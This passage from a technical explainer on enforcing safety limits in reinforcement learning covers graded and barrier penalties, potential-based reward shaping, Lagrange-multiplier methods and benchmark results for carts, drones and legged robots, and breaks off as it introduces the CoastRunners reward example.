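They solved this by splitting the constraint in two. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 applies only while the arms touch the debris. The tight limit has its own scale, which the approach can't affect, so the same drift now gives a ratio close to 1. They also raised p to 0.5 for this limit, which brings δ to about 0.5. With the old p of 0.25, δ would have been about 0.25, so the separate scale accounts for most of the increase.

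With the split constraints, the spacecraft succeeded in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials and the debris never hit its body. A version trained with a single constraint, whose limit switched from loose to tight on contact, succeeded in only 23.8 per cent. It reached and gripped the debris every time, but even in its successful trials the spacecraft was drifting at 0.014 metres per second at the end, compared with 0.003 for the split version.

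Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues attribute the failures to the shared scale. The example above exaggerates the effect for this version, whose limit during the approach was already 0.08 metres per second. A speed of 0.1 exceeds that limit by only 0.02, so the later drift would give a δ of about 0.13 instead of 0.03. The shared scale may therefore not explain the whole drop in success.

The limit on the debris's rotation needed similar treatment. The debris tumbles from the start, and the spacecraft can't slow it before contact. If the limit applied from the first step, it would reduce the reward throughout the approach. It could also hide other violations, since only the worst one counts. The limit therefore applied only after contact.

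## Penalties that begin before the boundary

A failure penalty applies only when the controller breaks a limit, which may be a second after the mistake that caused the violation. At 50 decisions a second, that is 50 steps. Most algorithms learn by bootstrapping, so the first crash lowers the estimated value of only the last state before it. Each further crash along the same route lowers the estimate one step further back, and the learner may need 50 crashes before the estimated value of the decisive action falls. Algorithms that use the rewards from many steps at once need fewer crashes, but they penalise all 50 actions when only one of them mattered. The learner also gets no signal from near misses, because a cart that stops 1 centimetre from the end of its track gets the same reward as a cart at the centre.

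Many designers therefore add a *graded penalty*, which starts some distance before the limit. The common formulas differ mainly in how they treat speed.

### Four penalties for one cart

Let d be the cart's distance from the end of the track in metres, and u its speed towards that end in metres per second. The first three penalties below apply only in a warning zone of width w, here the last 0.5 metres of the track. In practice, the designer multiplies each penalty by a weight.

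- Step: P = 1
- Quadratic: P = (1 − d/w)²
- Speed-scaled: P = u × (1 − d/w)², or 0 if the cart is moving away
- Barrier: P = max(0, u − αd), at any distance

The barrier penalty applies only to speed in excess of α times the remaining distance. With α at 1 per second, the cart can move at up to 0.4 m/s without penalty when it is 0.4 metres from the end, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 metres away. The table gives the penalty for a single step.

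| Penalty | 0.4 m away, 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m away, 1 m/s | 0.1 m away, 0.2 m/s | 0.1 m away, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Speed-scaled | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Barrier | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A linear penalty, which leaves out the square, would be 0.2 at the larger distance and 0.8 at the smaller one.

A slow cart spends more steps in the zone, so the totals for a whole approach look quite different. Suppose the cart rolls at constant speed from more than a metre away until it is 0.1 metres from the end, making 50 decisions a second. Ignoring discounting, the penalties add up to roughly these amounts:

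| Penalty | Approach at 0.2 m/s | Approach at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 100 | 20 |
| Quadratic | 21 | 4.3 |
| Speed-scaled | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Barrier | 1.3 | 20 |

Under the step and quadratic penalties, the slow approach loses five times as many points as the fast one. Under the speed-scaled penalty, the two lose the same number, because halving the speed halves the penalty per step but doubles the number of steps. Only the barrier penalty makes the fast approach worse. The step and quadratic penalties may be good enough if the cart has no reason to go near the end, but they are a poor way to teach it to arrive slowly.

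### Where the barrier formula comes from

Control engineers use a *barrier function*, h, which is positive inside the permitted region, zero at its edge and negative outside. They then require

ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. If h is the distance to the end of the track, this is the rule that speed must not exceed α times distance. A cart that always obeys it never reaches the end. Starting 0.4 metres away with α at 1, it still has at least 15 centimetres left after one second and 2 centimetres after three. In a *control barrier function*, h also has to be chosen so that the machine always has some action that satisfies the rule.

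The guarantee holds only if something enforces the rule at every step, as some safety filters do. A penalty only reduces the reward for breaking the rule, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight.

The first section's test for a lost cart gives an upper limit for α. With the pole upright and not turning, recovery is impossible once the cart's speed exceeds 3.83 times its distance from the end, which is the barrier rule's threshold when α is 3.83. A larger α therefore penalises only carts that are already lost. With α at 1, the penalty starts at about a quarter of the speed at which recovery becomes impossible, which leaves some room for a motor of limited strength.

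The rule also has to measure the distance to the boundary from the right point. The first section described a cart standing still at 2.2 metres with its pole tipping too fast to catch. Because the cart's speed is zero, the speed-scaled and barrier penalties are both zero, even though a violation is inevitable. Measuring the distance from x + ⅔θ, a point that moves with both the cart and the pole, solves this. With α at 3.83, the rule then matches the test exactly, and with α at 1, this state incurs a penalty of 0.54.

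### Shaping that cannot impose a limit

Some added rewards can't change which policy is best, however large they are. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) looked for such rewards because careless shaping had produced some well-known bugs. In one, a learner on a simulated bicycle rode in circles to keep collecting a reward meant to guide it to its goal.

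Their solution starts with a *potential*, Φ, a function that scores how promising each state is. At every step from a state s to the next state s′, the learner receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel, and so does every other potential along the way. Only the two ends remain:

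γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first of these terms vanishes in an endless episode if the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. The other depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If the best policy broke a limit before shaping, it remains the best policy and still breaks that limit.

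The earlier cart, for example, earns 10 points for ramming the end of its track. The designer sets Φ to −100 in the last half metre and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.99. The cart loses 99 points when it enters the zone, then gains 1 point for every step it stays there and 100 points when it leaves. Discounted back to the moment of entry, these gains come to exactly 99 points whether it leaves at once, later or never, so they cancel the loss and ramming the end is still the best policy.

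This calculation also shows how a potential can help a learner respect a limit. Suppose ramming also incurs a failure penalty of 20, so that staying away is already the best policy. The potential then penalizes the learner as soon as it enters the zone, long before learning would have carried the effect of the failure penalty back to the decisive action. This may help the learner find the best policy sooner, but the failure penalty still determines which policy is best. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is a bad guide to the task.

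The proof needs extra care when episodes end. If the cart crashes after T steps and the crash state keeps its potential of −100, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and it acts as an ordinary failure penalty of 99 points. A designer might then credit the shaping with safety that comes from this hidden penalty. A positive potential in a crash state is worse, because it rewards crashing. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. If an episode instead ends by time-out, the last state should keep its potential, because the learner still counts the value of continuing.

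*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, giving up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy in order to speed up learning more.

### A barrier term added to the reward

*Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) adds the whole expression ḣ + αh to the reward. Unlike the barrier penalty above, this term also rewards the controller for staying well within the constraint.

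The learner computes ḣ as the change in h over one step, divided by the step length, and over an episode these changes cancel much as potentials do. With steps of 0.02 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, they leave only a constant and a reward of 0.5h per step. With α at 1, the complete term therefore ranks policies the same way as a reward of 1.5h, which doesn't depend on speed. The link between speed and distance can still guide learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. The one-sided penalty, max(0, u − αd), does change it, because it gives no offsetting reward when the cart slows down or retreats.

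On the cart-pole task, Nilaksh and colleagues bounded the pole's angle and not the cart's position, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method keeps a cart on its track. With the bound at an angle φ, and a positive weight δ, the reward per step was

1 + δ[(φ² − θ²) − 2θθ′]

By the argument above, this mostly amounts to a bonus for keeping the pole upright, and the results fit that reading. From a starting lean of 40 degrees, the policy trained on this reward soon brought the pole close to vertical, while the policy trained on the standard reward kept swinging it about. Across a range of starting angles, the policy trained on this reward used 59 per cent as much energy as the standard one. A policy trained with an exponential barrier, which is nearly flat inside the bounds and falls steeply outside them, used 79 per cent as much as the standard one.

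They also bounded the joint angles of three simulated walkers. With the exponential barrier, the humanoid used about half as much energy for a given squared speed and reached the standard policy's top speed in 64 per cent of the training time. The four-legged Ant did so in 36 per cent. For Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the barrier saved only 8 per cent of the energy and 4 per cent of the training time.

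On a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, the policy trained on the standard reward moved unsteadily and fell, while the policy trained with the barrier term followed its commands without falling, after half as much training. The results are encouraging for energy use and training speed, but Nilaksh and colleagues didn't report how often any joint exceeded its bound, and they note that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

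### Fewer violations on the cart

Brunke and colleagues counted violations of a limit on the cart's position in a cart-pole task. They compared three versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO): the plain algorithm, one with a penalty when the cart came close to the limit, and one with a safety layer that corrected actions. They trained each version on more than nine hours of simulated experience and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

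All three versions eventually performed the task about equally well. The version with the near-boundary penalty broke the limit far less often during training than plain PPO, and the version with the safety layer broke it less often still. However, the safety layer needed careful tuning, especially the setting for how strongly it reacts near the limit.

In all three versions, a violation also ended the episode, so plain PPO already lost its future reward when it failed. The graded penalty still reduced violations, as one would expect if the main difficulty is that the learning signal from a crash reaches earlier actions too slowly. The violation counts are weaker evidence about the finished controllers, because they cover all of training, including the early attempts.

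### Obstacle penalties for drones

Drone researchers often use graded penalties to keep a distance from obstacles. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, trained drones to fly through cluttered spaces with a speed-scaled penalty:

P = u × [max(1 − d, 0)² + 2.5 ln(1 + e^(−32d))]

Here d is the gap in metres between the drone and the nearest obstacle, and u is the drone's speed towards that obstacle. The published formula has a plus sign in the exponent, which would wrongly make the penalty grow with distance. The quadratic part starts 1 metre away, and the logarithm matters only in the last few centimetres. When u is 5 m/s, the penalty is 1.25 at half a metre, 4.5 at 10 centimetres and 13.7 at contact.

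Zhang and colleagues included the speed factor to make the drone slow down. As with the cart, the total penalty for an approach to a given distance is the same at any speed, so it gives the drone no reason to slow down. Their training method may give it one, because it puts less weight on later effects, and a lower speed means a smaller penalty at any single step. Another benefit of the factor is that a drone flying parallel to a wall incurs no penalty, however close it is.

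In tests, the drones got through complex environments in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 60 per cent for the best earlier system. The two systems differed in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the penalty.

*E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for training drone control policies and moving them to real hardware, offers a similar formula and a simpler one. They used the simpler one for racing among random obstacles. It divides 0.01 by the distance to the nearest obstacle plus a small constant. The drone also earned 0.9 points per metre of progress and 5 for reaching a goal, and lost 4 for a crash.

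These weights make the penalty for approaching an obstacle very mild. At 10 m/s and 30 commands a second, the drone moves 33 centimetres per step and receives 0.3 points for it. The drone's arms are 7.5 centimetres long, so if the distance is measured from its centre, the obstacle penalty is at most about 0.13 when an arm touches something. Flying close to an obstacle therefore still yields a net reward, as long as the drone doesn't hit it.

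The trained policy nevertheless completed three simulated tracks with a 100 per cent success rate, at top speeds above 10 m/s. Sun and colleagues trained it on progressively harder courses and didn't test this task without the obstacle term, so the crash penalty and the gradual training may account for most of this success.

### How wide the zone should be

A warning zone has to begin while the controller can still prevent failure. At 1 m/s with the pole upright, the cart can no longer avoid failure once it is within 26 centimetres of the end, so a 10-centimetre zone would start too late. It would still apply the penalty a few steps earlier, which lowers the failure penalty required, but it wouldn't distinguish recoverable approaches from unrecoverable ones. A fast machine can also cross a narrow zone between decisions. The racing drone above travels 33 centimetres in that time, so it could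 go from outside a 10-centimetre zone to a collision in a single step.

If the penalty zone is too wide, a robot may learn to avoid a passage it needs to use. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for getting through a corridor that leaves 20 centimetres on either side, and the trip takes 50 steps. With a quadratic penalty that starts at 50 centimetres and counts only the nearest wall, the robot loses 0.36 points per step even on the centre line, or 18 points in all, so the best policy is to stay outside. With a 20-centimetre zone, the same trip along the centre line incurs no penalty.

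Some tasks leave almost no room for a penalty zone. Gerdpratoom, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal*, flew a drone through a tilted gap with 6 centimetres to spare on each side. A zone wider than that around the frame would penalise even a perfect pass. They instead computed the clearance at each corner of a box around the drone, rewarding corners inside the opening and penalising those outside it. This also penalises a drone in the right place at the wrong angle, which matters because a roll error of more than 23 degrees would make it hit the frame.

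A reward for distance from the boundary can make a controller overcautious even without a narrow passage. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch trained a simulated car to drive as fast as possible within changing speed limits. They derived a safety score from a formally verified model of a train protection system. The score is highest well inside the limits, so adding it at every step could encourage overcautious driving. Their main reward therefore used the score only when the car broke the model's rules. The cars trained this way still drove further below the speed limit than a car trained on a hand-tuned reward, and some entered zones with a lower limit too fast.

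### Terms that cancel or hide one another

Designers often give each obstacle its own penalty and add them up, but the sum can cancel the signal that should steer the robot away from the obstacles. Suppose a corridor is 40 centimetres wide, and each wall has a penalty that rises linearly from 0 at a distance of 50 centimetres to 1 at contact. Every centimetre the robot moves away from one wall brings it a centimetre closer to the other, so the total is 1.2 everywhere in the corridor. The penalties discourage the robot from entering the corridor but do nothing to keep it off the walls once it is inside. Squaring each penalty before adding avoids this, because the total then rises from 0.72 at the centre to 1.04 at either wall.

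Counting only the worst term can also hide shrinking safety margins. Qian and Mitsch's safety score takes the minimum over several requirements, including some that demand an exact value, such as braking at full force. Such a requirement scores zero when the car meets it, so the minimum can stay at zero while the margin on every other requirement shrinks. They solved this by leaving exact requirements out of the minimum once the car meets them. The minimum also compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units can decide which requirement sets the score.

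They tried to correct the balance by rescaling the speed terms, with a stronger penalty for speeding and another for driving well below the limit. They tested this on a version of the model that deliberately favoured reaching each speed limit at the end of its zone. The car sped up towards 80 km/h at the end of the 80 km/h zone and was then too fast for the 40 km/h zone that followed.

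## Adjusting the penalty weight during training

With most of the penalties described so far, if the controller breaks its limit too often, the designer has to choose a larger weight and train again. Alternatively, the designer can set the limit and let the training algorithm adjust the weight, raising it while the controller exceeds the limit and lowering it while the controller is below the limit.

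### A limit kept apart from the reward

The usual framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards and a discount factor. The constrained version adds a cost for each step, which the algorithm records separately from the reward, and a limit d on the expected total cost of an episode. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

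maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return and C(π) is the expected total cost. If every unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs 0, C(π) without discounting is the average number of unsafe steps per episode. A robot with several limits has a separate cost for each.

The most common way to solve this problem is to combine the return and the cost in one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

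L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The weight λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which can't be negative. While λ stays fixed, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ points per unsafe step, since the term λd is the same for every policy. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost C and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

Here η is a step size that the designer picks. Suppose a cart counts as unsafe beyond 2 metres from the centre of its track, the limit is 5 unsafe steps per episode, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. If the cart averages 25 unsafe steps in the first batch, 11 in the second and 3 in the third, the updates are:

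| Batch | Average unsafe steps | Update | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 + 0.1 × (25 − 5) | 2.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.0 + 0.1 × (11 − 5) | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 + 0.1 × (3 − 5) | 2.4 |

The cart's penalty for an unsafe step is 0 points in the first batch, 2 in the second and 2.6 in the third. The multiplier λ stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the average cost is below the limit.

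### What the designer now chooses

The designer still has to choose the limit and the step size, but no longer has to decide how many points an unsafe step is worth. The limit is in units that an engineer can check on the machine. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) limited the joint torque of a simulated four-legged robot to 75 newton metres (its physical maximum was 80) and allowed it to exceed that limit in at most 0.005 per cent of steps. A limit of this kind needs both a threshold and a permitted frequency.

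The step size affects how quickly and smoothly training reaches the limit, but not where the limit is. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing against fixed penalties in deep learning, consider this the main practical difference from choosing a fixed penalty weight, since a bad weight changes the problem being solved. They add that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no controller can meet the limit.

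### Two problems that a fixed weight can't solve

Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which a fixed penalty fails. The controller chooses once between staying where it is, which earns nothing, and taking an action that earns 1 point and leads to failure. With a discount factor of 0.1, a controller that takes the risky action with probability θ has an expected return and a discounted risk that both equal 0.1θ. If the permitted risk is 0.01, the best controller takes the risky action 10 per cent of the time.

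With a failure penalty of p, which arrives one step after the reward, the return becomes

0.1θ × (1 − 0.1p)

The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10, because the bracket is positive, and never fails if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the bracket is zero and every policy has the same return. The right policy is therefore optimal only at a penalty of 10, and even then the algorithm has no basis for selecting it over any other.

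In an example without states or time, Ramirez and colleagues choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees, where cos x is 0.866. A fixed penalty with weight c turns this into minimising cos x + c sin x. The table gives this sum at three angles.

| Weight c | 0° | 30° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
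| 0.9 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 |

The minimum is at 90 degrees for weights below 1, which breaks the limit by as much as possible, and at 0 degrees for weights above 1, which uses none of the permitted 0.5. No weight puts the minimum at 30 degrees.

Randomisation connects the two examples. If a coin toss decided between 0 and 90 degrees, sin x and cos x would both average 0.5, which meets the limit on sin x and is much better than 0.866 for cos x. At a weight of 1, these two angles tie, just as all policies tie in the first example at a penalty of 10.

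A reinforcement learning policy can choose its actions at random. Massiani and colleagues explain that, for this reason, tasks with finitely many states and actions always have some penalty that makes the constrained solution one of the optimal policies. But that solution may be a mixture of reckless and cautious behaviour, and the penalised return doesn't determine the proportions.

### Penalising only the excess

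Both examples use a *weighted sum*, which penalises the whole cost, including the part within the limit. An *exact penalty* applies only to the excess:

c × max(0, cost − limit)

In the angle problem, the quantity to minimise becomes cos x + c × max(0, sin x − 0.5). Up to 30 degrees there is no penalty, so the value falls from 1 to 0.866. Beyond 30 degrees the curve bends downwards, so its lowest point is at either 30 or 90 degrees. The value at 90 degrees is 0.5c, which is more than 0.866 when c is above 1.73, so the minimum is at 30 degrees for any weight above 1.73. In the other example, any weight above 1 on the excess risk makes a 10 per cent chance of failure the single best choice.

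Ramirez and colleagues therefore say their criticism does not apply to methods that penalise only violations. But these methods still need a large enough weight, which has the drawbacks for training described earlier.

To impose an exact penalty on average cost, the training algorithm has to measure the average over many episodes and switch the penalty off when the average is low enough. Subtracting a fixed number of points for each unsafe step produces only a weighted sum over an episode, because a single step gives no information about whether the average is above the limit.

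The weighted sum and the exact penalty are identical only when the limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so the excess over zero is then the entire cost. Massiani and colleagues' theorem that a large enough failure penalty gives the best safe controller covers this case.

### The work of tuning

Ramirez and colleagues measured how much work it can take to find a suitable fixed weight. They trained a small image classifier that was allowed to use at most half of its connections. With a weight of 0.001 it used 84.5 per cent of them, and with a weight of 1 it used 25.3 per cent. They then narrowed the range and reached 50.5 per cent at a weight of 0.221, which they accepted as close enough. The search took seven complete training runs, whereas in earlier work, training with a multiplier had met the same kind of limit in one run.

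In another test, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed weights between 0 and 100 came within a percentage point of that target. The closest gave 75 per cent, with 74 per cent of the training examples classified correctly. When the same 20 numbers were used as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 of them hit the target, with 84 per cent classified correctly. The multiplier made each run about 5 per cent longer in this test and less than 2 per cent longer in the first.

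In nearly all successful runs, the multiplier settled at about 1.83. A fixed weight of 1.83 would probably have worked too, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found it. On this problem, the main benefit of the multiplier was therefore avoiding that search. Neither test involved control, where each batch of data also depends on the current policy.

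For legged robots, the burden can be larger. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite a reward function with 16 terms and 11 separately chosen values, and report that adjusting one setting may take four more training runs. Their method, ROGER, calculates the weights directly from how close the robot is to each limit. With a single limit, the weights are

penalty weight = min((penalty / threshold)², 1)

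task weight = 1 − penalty weight

A 60-kilogram four-legged robot was trained to walk forwards without rolling or pitching by more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The designer specifies this limit instead of a penalty weight. If the robot typically rolls by 0.1 radians and doesn't pitch, the penalty for rolling has a weight of 0.25 and the reward for speed has a weight of 0.75. If the typical roll reaches 0.2 radians, the weight on speed falls to zero.

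In simulation, ROGER kept violations close to zero throughout training and earned up to 50 per cent more task reward than comparable methods. A real robot then learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling. But a fixed penalty also did well in simulation, with only three violations in 25,000 steps. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong had chosen its weight by systematically searching many settings. The comparison therefore supports adaptive weights mainly as a way to avoid that search and make the robot walk faster.

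### Accountability and the case for fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues' other main argument is that stated limits make teams more accountable. A stated limit is a claim that other people can check, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight can relax the requirement by the same amount, but it looks like routine tuning. If a team cuts a robot's collision penalty from 100 to 50 because training has stalled, the reward function doesn't show how many more collisions they are now willing to accept.

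A fixed penalty can be preferable in some cases. Some quantities, such as the smoothness of a robot's movements, are preferences without a natural threshold, so any hard limit would be arbitrary. A fixed penalty also works with any standard training program, and moderate tuning often gives good enough results. Adjusting a multiplier during training adds difficulties, because the algorithm must estimate the average cost from noisy samples and the updates may never converge.

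A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same problem, which is correct but doesn't help an engineer whose robot stays within its limit only in the simulator.

One approach is to use penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. For control, this leaves out an important case: a requirement that permits no violations at all. A fixed failure penalty can then be enough in theory, whereas a multiplier λ can rise but never fall, because the measured cost can never be below the limit of zero. If random disturbances cause an occasional crash, λ keeps growing for as long as training continues.

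### The Safety Gym benchmark

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who released the Safety Gym tasks in 2019, made an influential early comparison of these methods. They tested two ordinary learning algorithms, the same two with Lagrange multipliers, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a more elaborate method that looks for the best small policy change expected to keep cost within the limit.

The versions with multipliers found useful controllers that met their limits, and did better than CPO. Massiani and colleagues cite this benchmark result in support of penalties, but it is weak evidence for fixed weights because the penalty weights changed during training. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) also describes the result as showing that simple multiplier methods can match or beat more sophisticated ones.

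### Delay and oscillation

Multipliers react late and tend to overshoot. Massiani and colleagues' example, in which the best policy changes abruptly at a penalty of 10, shows both problems. Suppose the penalty starts at 0, the step size is 10, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current penalty. A policy that always fails has a risk of 0.1, which is 0.09 above the limit, so the penalty rises by 0.9. A policy that never fails is 0.01 below the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.1.

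The controller fails in each of the first 12 rounds, until the penalty reaches 10.8. It then repeats a cycle of nine safe rounds, during which the penalty drifts back down, followed by one failure. The long-run failure rate is the required 10 per cent. But each policy either always fails or never fails, and the engineer gets whichever policy was current when training stopped.

A neural network changes more gradually, so its costs swing up and down instead of jumping. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong suggest the delay is one reason robots trained with multipliers still violate their constraints while learning. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the swings bigger.

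One remedy is to make the weight respond to both the current violation and the accumulated total. On the angle problem, Ramirez and colleagues found that ordinary multiplier updates either oscillated around the correct angle or got stuck at 0 or 90 degrees. With strongly damped updates, the method found the correct angle for every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. A multiplier can therefore find a solution that no fixed weight can, but here it needed an extra setting for the damping.

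### A temporary extra penalty

Damping of this kind is equivalent to the *augmented Lagrangian*, an older method from numerical optimisation that adds a quadratic penalty for the excess. Ding and colleagues combine it with PPO. Their algorithm maximises

J − λ × (C − d) − (β/2) × max(0, C − d)²

where β is a fixed number. While the controller is over the limit, the effective penalty for each unit of cost is λ + β × (C − d). If λ is 2, β is 0.5 and the cart averages 6 unsafe steps too many, each unsafe step loses it 5 points. When the cart is back at the limit, this falls to 2 at once, without waiting for λ to change. A quadratic penalty alone would always leave a small violation, but here the multiplier removes it, so β can stay finite.

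A second version, PPO-EAL-m, also adjusts the multiplier according to how the cost has changed since the last update. If the cost is still too high but falling quickly, λ rises less, which reduces overshooting.

Ding and colleagues tested both versions on a cart and pole, a cart with a double pendulum, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. The table shows how often the four-legged robot broke each of its limits near the end of training.

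| Method | Joint position (1% allowed) | Joint speed (0.1% allowed) | Joint torque (0.005% allowed) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without limits | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.19 |
| PPO with a plain multiplier | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
| PPO-EAL-m | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

The plain multiplier also met all three limits, so PPO-EAL-m's advantage here was about 2 per cent more reward. The difference was much larger on the robot arm, where both methods met the limits but PPO-EAL-m earned 33.7 points and the plain multiplier 18.7.

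The figures in the table come from a single random seed. When Ding and colleagues repeated the four-legged task with five seeds, PPO-EAL-m clearly met every limit with two seeds, narrowly missed one limit with a third, and failed with the other two. Without the extra adjustment, the method met every limit with only one of the five seeds. PPO-EAL-m's average over the five seeds was within the limits, but an engineer deploys a single policy, which may still exceed them.

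The method's proof requires β to be above some finite threshold, but Ding and colleagues set β to the multiplier's small step size in their experiments. When they made β 50 or 100 times larger, the robot exceeded some of its limits. They suggest that a large quadratic term amplifies noise in the updates.

They also trained a robot arm to fit a gear onto a shaft, with a limit of 15 newtons on the contact force, and tested it on real hardware. It succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 attempts, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary PPO. In successful attempts, the average peak force fell from 53.4 newtons to 28.7, and to 21.5 with PPO-EAL-m. Both averages were still above 15 newtons, but training allowed the force to exceed that limit in up to 0.2 per cent of steps, so brief peaks didn't necessarily violate the constraint.

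The comparison didn't include PPO with a fixed force penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the multiplier. Ding and colleagues describe these constraints as soft and plan to add a safety filter.

### A correction scaled to the constraint

*CSPO* also adds a temporary penalty while the controller is over its limit, but scales it according to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. If the average cost is 10 above the limit, for example, a large correction would overshoot when small changes to the network's parameters lower the cost a lot, and a small correction would take too long when they hardly affect it.

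To a first approximation, the shortest change that brings the cost back to the limit has length

(C − d) / ‖∇C‖

where ‖∇C‖, the size of the gradient, measures how steeply the cost changes with the parameters. An excess of 10 takes a change of length 1 where the slope is 10, and of length 5 where the slope is 2. *CSPO* aims for a set fraction of this correction, 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for walking and running. Below the limit the extra term is zero, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem.

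The experiments used nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, each with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. These are the results for the four navigation tasks, averaged over the end of training, with the return first and the cost second.

| Task | *CSPO* | PPO with a plain multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8, cost 23.7 | 21.8, cost 22.0 | 22.6, cost 26.9 |
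| PointButton | 10.2, cost 24.4 | 9.1, cost 24.1 | 7.0, cost 25.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.1, cost 24.0 | 27.7, cost 26.8 | 26.7, cost 27.4 |
| CarButton | 0.70, cost 23.4 | 0.52, cost 25.8 | 0.85, cost 33.3 |

*CSPO* was the only one of these three methods to stay below the limit on all four tasks. The differences in return were mostly small compared with the variation between the five training runs. On HalfCheetah, a running task, *CSPO* earned 2,008 points, while FOCOPS, a competing method, earned 2,871 and also met the limit.

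*CSPO*'s clearest improvement was that training recovered faster after the average cost rose above the limit. On PointGoal, recovery took about 3 rounds of 20,000 steps, compared with 7 for the plain multiplier. On Ant, a four-legged walker, it took 5 rounds instead of 14, though an augmented Lagrangian method was slightly faster than *CSPO*. *CSPO* didn't always reduce violations. Both it and the plain multiplier recorded about 122 on Ant, and on PointButton *CSPO* recorded 104, compared with 83 for the plain multiplier.

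### Limits met only on average

Even a multiplier that settles perfectly enforces only the limit the designer set, which is usually on the average cost over episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. With a plain multiplier method, the average cost was 19.2, but the car exceeded 25 in 29 per cent of episodes, and its cost in those episodes averaged 48.

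One solution is to constrain the amount by which each episode's cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and two episodes cost 0 and 40. Their average cost is 20, which satisfies the usual constraint. Their excesses are 0 and 15, which average 7.5 and violate a constraint that allows no excess. Low-cost episodes can therefore no longer offset high-cost ones. The controller also receives its remaining budget as an input, so it can act more cautiously as the budget runs out.

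This constraint has a limit of zero, so the multiplier would only rise. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a small tolerance, which lets the multiplier fall again once the excess is small enough.

In one comparison, changing only the constraint reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 32.6 to 0.7 per cent, but also reduced the average return from 36.8 to 30.1. A single policy was also trained for a range of budgets, so that an engineer can change the limit without retraining. With a budget of 25, this policy had a higher return of 33.3, but it exceeded the budget in 9.4 per cent of episodes.

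## Racing and game-playing controllers

Racing games and sports are useful for testing penalties because their rules already forbid leaving the course or hitting an opponent. A controller can also practise for thousands of hours without causing damage when it crashes. It is hard to train the controller to obey the rules and still compete to win.

### A boat race with no price on crashing

An early, often-cited failure occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a controller that the company trained with the game's score as its reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

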